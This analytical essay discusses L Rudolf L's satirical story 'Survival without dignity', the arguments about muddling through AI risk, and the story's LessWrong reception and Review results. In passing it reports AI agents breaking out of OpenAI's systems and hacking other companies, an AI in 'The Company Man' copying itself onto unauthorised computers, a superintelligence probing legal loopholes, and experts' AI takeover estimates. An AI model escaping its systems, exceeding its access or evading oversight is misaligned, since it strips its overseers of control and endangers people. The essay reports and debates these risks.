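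Pessimists and optimists can both use this arithmetic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2021 report, divided the case for an AI catastrophe into six premises and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5% by 2070, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Nate Soares replied in 2022 that it is survival, not catastrophe, that requires many things to happen together. Multiplying six probabilities gives a small answer for either outcome, so the disagreement is over which outcome depends on many conditions.

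Karnofsky's argument also depends on a different sort of luck from the story's. Whether human-level AI is easy to align is largely a single fact. If it is easy, it is probably easy for every company, and many later dangers shrink together. This is more like winning one coin toss than six, so his case is much more plausible than Anthony's.

### The man who woke up

Some readers suggested, based on the string of coincidences in *Survival without dignity*, that the story was about "anthropic immortality", the idea that people can only find themselves in histories in which they survived, however unlikely those are. L Rudolf L replied that he had not thought of this but that it was a very reasonable interpretation.

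Whatever L Rudolf L intended, the narrator is a biased witness. Suppose there were 64 possible histories, each with its own narrator in hospital, and humanity survived in only one. Only that narrator would wake up and hear a funny story about how everything worked out.

Philosophers disagree about how much he should learn from being alive. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that humanity's chance of survival was 90% or 10%. If he treats waking up as ordinary evidence, he should now be 90% confident that the true figure was 90%. Others object that he could not have observed anything else, so he should stay at 50%. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued along similar lines in 2010 that people will tend to underestimate the kinds of catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing. On the other side, the philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing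 squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have wondered why he was alive if they had hit him, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose.

The problem weakens Anthony's nuclear examples less. One accidental explosion in North Carolina would have left plenty of historians alive, so the absence of any such explosion since 1945 is evidence that the safeguards were better than nothing. The absence of a full nuclear war is weaker evidence because fewer people would have survived to record one, and the absence of an AI takeover that kills everyone is the weakest because nobody would.

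Even if the narrator may conclude that the odds were good, he can't conclude that the policies were good. The LessWrong post *Our work is low skill expression* makes a related point about poker, where a strong professional's edge over a competent player is only about five percent of the money wagered, and luck outweighs skill until they have played roughly a hundred thousand hands. The post recommends holding a diverse set of bets when it is this hard to tell good play from bad. Humanity goes through the transition to advanced AI only once, so a good result would be weak evidence that anyone had made good decisions.

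### An AI that obeys the law

The story is full of accidents, but it also includes one large technical success, a superintelligence that obeys the law. A reader pointed out that this requires an alignment method that still works when a superintelligence looks for loopholes, which might include persuading people that a Dyson sphere is pretty. The reader also asked why nobody builds an AI without the legal restraint.

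L Rudolf L conceded both points. He said he had introduced legal compliance into his satirical short story without any real justification, and that how to achieve it was an open technical problem he had not solved. He called the absence of an unrestricted AI a plot hole.

These concessions matter more than the improbable details about Mars. In Karnofsky's terms, the story assumes a partial solution to the alignment problem and then ignores half of the deployment problem. Without obedient AI, the zoning rules would have no effect. Even the visa queue seems to need obedient AI, although companies that fear prosecution could perhaps control their AIs for a while. Anyone who uses the story to argue for muddling through would therefore have to explain how the AIs came to be obedient, and Anthony's "a lot of engineering schlep" hardly explains it.

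### What the author argues in earnest

L Rudolf L's serious essays are less cheerful about the ordinary incentives that rescue people in the story. In December 2024, less than two months after the story, he published "By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) He argued that money, factories and data centres would become more valuable compared with people if AI could replace human labour. Those who already hold power could then buy results directly, without having to attract talented workers. States and companies would have less reason to look after ordinary people, and outsiders would find it harder to change society.

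This undermines the most plausible step in Anthony's history. Threatened workers in the story still have votes, jobs and some economic power, so they can shut AIs out of the economy. If L Rudolf L's essay is right, that power fades as AI takes over their work, so they would have to act early. In the story they win in 2029, after only about two years of mass job losses.

L Rudolf L's "A History of the Future, 2025–2040" (February 2025) is a long scenario in which he tried to be as specific as possible about how current trends might continue. In the comments on "Survival without dignity", he had complained that there were few concrete scenarios about advanced AI, especially hopeful ones. In the longer scenario, rogue AI does not take over, but human work loses much of its economic importance. He evidently took survival without a grand plan seriously as a possibility. He seems to have worried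 about how much control people would have over their lives afterwards, which "Survival without dignity" addresses mostly through jokes about AI partners.

### Where the argument stands in 2026

Yudkowsky still doesn't expect luck to save anyone, but he now puts more weight on politics. In *The Problem*, an introduction that Yudkowsky co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) say that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked a year since the publication of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by giving away copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". They reported that AI agents had broken out of OpenAI's systems that spring and hacked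 other companies in July, and that OpenAI began to explain itself only at the end of that month. This was a mixed result for anyone counting on early feedback, because there was a warning but outsiders heard about it late.

Karnofsky went to work at Anthropic in 2025. In his essay he had credited much of his thinking to conversations with two people, one of whom, Paul Christiano, has since given a much more urgent warning. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, and he recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant AIs pursuing their own goals when nobody, including the American president, could stop them. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

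Christiano gave shorter-term figures in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He thought a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more likely than 10% if companies take no precautions that slow them down. He saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. In his view, no single existing approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AIs will find the answer themselves while they are rapidly improving. One part of the interview is titled "The best plan we have is to build the plane as we fly it". Karnofsky hoped for something similar in 2023, but with much more time to do it.

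Even odds are consistent with Karnofsky's claim, which was only that the chance of survival was above 10%. They also put humanity near the steepest part of the success curve. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models from theft, rather than rely on luck, and said that "they should stop that right now" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also said there was very little chance that the transition would look smooth (excerpt discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

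Muddling through looks much more sensible to people who expect AI to behave like earlier technologies. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, and rejects the picture of it as something like a separate species. If they are right, societies should have time to make mistakes and correct them, as Lindblom described. However, Mowshowitz says that AI has since progressed faster than even people who predicted fast progress expected, which counts against this view.

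However, people who expect slower AI progress may still want to plan rather than improvise. Later in November, Patel recorded a discussion between the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, while Erdil put the chance at about 20%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) summarised them as agreeing that even the lower figure was high enough that civilisation needed a plan that made sense.

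## How readers and the LessWrong 2024 Review received it

"Survival without dignity" was popular with LessWrong readers. By June 2026 it had 410 karma, the forum's score based on readers' votes, which gives more weight to established users. That put it 12th among all 2024 posts in LessWrong's listing and made it L Rudolf L's highest-scoring post of the year. It drew only 30 comments, while his essay on capital after AGI drew 109 with 100 fewer points. Readers apparently found less to argue about in the story.

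LessWrong's podcast of curated and popular posts, which includes every post with at least 125 karma, released an audio version just under half an hour long. The story seems to have attracted little public discussion outside the forum.

### What readers said

Many of the comments just praise the jokes. One reader especially liked Anthony's slip of calling X "Twitter" in 2045. Another half expected Anthony to turn out to be an android running on a language model, because of his name, which presumably reminded them of the AI company Anthropic.

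A few readers treated the story as a forecast. One expected the real future to look more like it than like either of the usual alternatives, in which everyone dies at once or somebody definitively solves alignment. This reader predicted many competing powers and AIs that nobody can fully trust, though they mostly follow the law, with a growing number of loopholes. Another read it as a story about a slowdown, in which courts regulate AI so heavily that companies lose interest in improving it, and disasters then set technology back. That describes the first half of the story well, but by 2038 a superintelligence is on its way to dismantling the planets.

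One reader regretted that so little science fiction takes recent AI into account. A user called Tapatakt suggested that this is because a novel about AI goes out of date while its author is still writing it. L Rudolf L thought a practised writer could manage 2,000 words a day and finish a novel in 150 days, including planning and revision, and that an outdated story isn't necessarily a bad one (*All of L Rudolf L's Comments + Replies*). Parts of his own story dated quickly. Anthony has OpenAI's o3 models waiting for visas in about 2029. OpenAI announced the real o3 less than seven weeks after the story came out, but the joke still works because it is about the visa queue.

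Donald Hobson, the most critical reader, said the war of mirrors made no sense because diffraction, the spreading of light waves, limits how tightly a mirror can focus a beam. He also thought the armies couldn't tell a real animal from nanobots disguised as one, so they would have to burn so much that nobody could live on the ground. L Rudolf L was delighted by the criticism and wrote that he had begun to worry about LessWrong, because the story had passed 200 karma and 20 comments without any complaints about the details.

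He replied with a calculation that assumed the mirrors float 10 kilometres up and have to concentrate sunlight to 10 million watts per square metre, about the intensity of an industrial laser that cuts metal. He found that even if 99% of the power were wasted, a disc of mirrors 18 metres across would be enough, with a beam about 3 millimetres wide. (His formula gives a disc of about 3 metres.) He hadn't known this when he wrote the story, and was surprised that the disc could be so small.

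The calculation treats the sun as a point. The sun is about half a degree across as seen from Earth, so mirrors 10 kilometres away can't focus its light into a spot much less than 90 metres wide. To reach the intensity he wanted, the disc would have to be at least 8 kilometres across with no losses, and with 99% losses no arrangement of mirrors could do it. So Hobson was right about the danger to people on the ground, although the main limit is the sun's apparent size, not diffraction. He added that nanobots could be as small as bacteria and hide under leaves, clothes or roofs, and a beam strong enough to reach one indoors would burn a hole in the house.

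Hobson also raised the objections about law-abiding AI that L Rudolf L conceded. While answering them, L Rudolf L noticed that his ending was more complicated than necessary. A Dyson sphere that blocks the sun would spoil every view on Earth, so Californians could have objected from home without anyone building holiday homes on Mercury.

### How the Review works

Karma mostly reflects what people thought of a post when it was new. LessWrong holds a Review about a year later to find out which posts have lasting value, and the 2024 Review ran over the winter of 2025–26. In the first round, users can vote on any post from the year, and a post needs at least two positive votes to advance. A month of written reviews follows, and any post with at least one review then goes to a final vote.

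Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, a vote of strength 4 uses 10, and a vote of strength 9, the strongest, uses 45. A voter could therefore give the strongest vote to eleven posts, or a vote of strength 4 to fifty. Established users' votes count for more here too. The moderators mostly follow the result when they choose the year's best posts, but they keep some editorial discretion.

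LessWrong users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671 of them. Of those, 196 had at least one review and a positive vote total, and 50 entered the "Best of LessWrong" collection. 363 people voted, but only 135 cast six or more votes. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* reports 662 nominations, with 209 posts that met both conditions, out of 6,264 posts written that year. The number of posts fell by almost a quarter from 2023 to 2024 while the number of nominations hardly changed, which suggests that the Review depends more on how much its participants can read than on how many posts are written.

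### The story's one review

"Survival without dignity" received one review, which appeared in LessWrong's feed in early 2026. The reviewer still likes the story, calls it "a good joke" with good satirical world-building, and hopes it helps people remember what muddling through is. But the reviewer admits that Tomás B.'s "The Company Man" is now better satirical fiction about AI risk, and that "Survival without dignity" contains less insight than "A Disneyland Without Children".

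L Rudolf L very probably wrote this review himself. The reviewer "admits" that "A Disneyland Without Children", another L Rudolf L story, is better, and someone with no stake in this one would hardly put it that way. L Rudolf L also reviewed at least one of his other posts that season. The organisers had asked reviewers to describe concrete effects, such as how many people they had sent a post to and what it helped those people understand. This reviewer only expresses a hope, so the review is weak evidence that the story changed how anyone thinks.

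In Tomás B.'s *The Company Man* (2025), the narrator improves the algorithms of an addictive video app and avoids guilt by pretending to himself that he is a corporate psychopath. His employer moves him to a secret project to build an AI that can automate AI development. He thinks it will almost certainly kill everyone, but he owns shares in the company and might end up with several galaxies. The project's chief scientist wants to marry the resulting superintelligence. The chief executive worried about AI risk until a drug-induced vision in Peru convinced him that all minds are one. Esther, the woman the narrator loves, has joined because she thinks somebody sane should be in the room when things go wrong.

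Esther is in the room when the AI starts copying its training onto computers it isn't supposed to use. The narrator types a command that might shut everything down, and Esther only has to press enter, but the chief executive tells her not to and she hesitates. Then the power goes out. She later explains that she was used to doing what she was told, though the narrator doubts the command would have worked.

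This is nearly the reverse of L Rudolf L's "Survival without dignity", where petty motives keep saving people. Officials there avoid starting a war because they fear embarrassment, while Esther's obedience keeps her from stopping a catastrophe. The reviewer's ranking seems fair, because Tomás B.'s characters have recognisable reasons for what they do, while Anthony mainly serves to introduce the next absurdity.

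"The Company Man" also had critics, even though it passed 500 karma and the moderators promoted it. One reader felt only disgust and couldn't see what there was to learn. Another replied that the story had brought to life several kinds of people they had only heard mentioned, including the insider who expects to be in the right place at the right time. The story also prompted a LessWrong post called *beware of well written posts*. Its author had been captivated by the story, but wondered after reading the comments what it had taught. He or she advises readers to be wary of anything that makes them laugh out loud, since their enjoyment has no bearing on whether an argument is true. That warning could also apply to "Survival without dignity", which at least one reader reported laughing out loud at many times.

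The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase "a Disneyland without children" for a future full of technological wonders with nobody left to enjoy them. In L Rudolf L's 2023 story of that name, space travellers find a planet of automated factories and learn how machines replaced the people who had lived there. He wrote it partly because the few realistic stories he knew about AI catastrophe were about sudden takeovers, while many people worry more about slow ones. A user called the gears to ascension complained that the story spends a long time on the discovery of the planet and too little on how basic AI came to replace humans.

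That complaint doesn't apply to "Survival without dignity", which consists almost entirely of intermediate steps, but these steps are separate accidents. The earlier story follows one process, in which an economy gradually stops needing people, and readers can look for signs of it in the real world. This is probably what the reviewer meant by insight.

### Popular posts and lasting ones

The story's final rank is unclear. LessWrong's summaries of the 2024 winners cover 49 of the 50 posts, and "Survival without dignity" is not among them. It probably missed the list, since any of the 147 remaining posts, out of 196 with a review and a positive total, could have taken the last place. L Rudolf L did make the list with a long review of *Planecrash*, an enormous fantasy story that Yudkowsky co-wrote and that sets out much of his philosophy. That review had 385 karma, 25 less than "Survival without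 dignity".

Popular posts often miss the list of 49. Eleven posts from 2024 had more karma than the story, and only four of them made the list. Three of the other seven (a fundraising appeal, an album of songs and a collection of OpenAI emails) had no reviews and so couldn't reach the final vote. Of the 50 posts with the most karma, 19 made the list. L Rudolf L's essay on capital also missed it, although the essay is entirely serious and had two reviews, so being a joke isn't necessarily why the story failed.

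Some voters probably held the story's jokes against it. One reviewer called a different satire well executed but wanted it kept out of the top 50 because "this is not a satire website". The winners still include a comic fable in which a kingdom uses prediction markets to anticipate the Demon King's attacks, and he buys shares in an attack on a particular fortress and then attacks it. They also include a dialogue by Yudkowsky in which a Ponzi scheme's spokesperson argues that the scheme must be sound because it has always paid out. Each teaches the reader to recognise a particular mistake. "Survival without dignity" has no lesson that definite, which may have made it harder to justify spending points on it.

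High karma and a low Review total would not be enough to show that readers liked "Survival without dignity" but did not endorse it, although a defender of the Review has suggested comparing the two to find such posts. An upvote takes almost no effort, and readers can give one simply because the story made them laugh. The Review asks a much smaller group to divide limited points among important intellectual contributions, so someone who loved the story could reasonably give it none. A low total might also mean that few of the voters had read it. The individual votes would help distinguish these cases, because a string of negative votes would mean that people had turned against the story, while a few weak positive ones would mean that they liked it but preferred to give their points to other posts.
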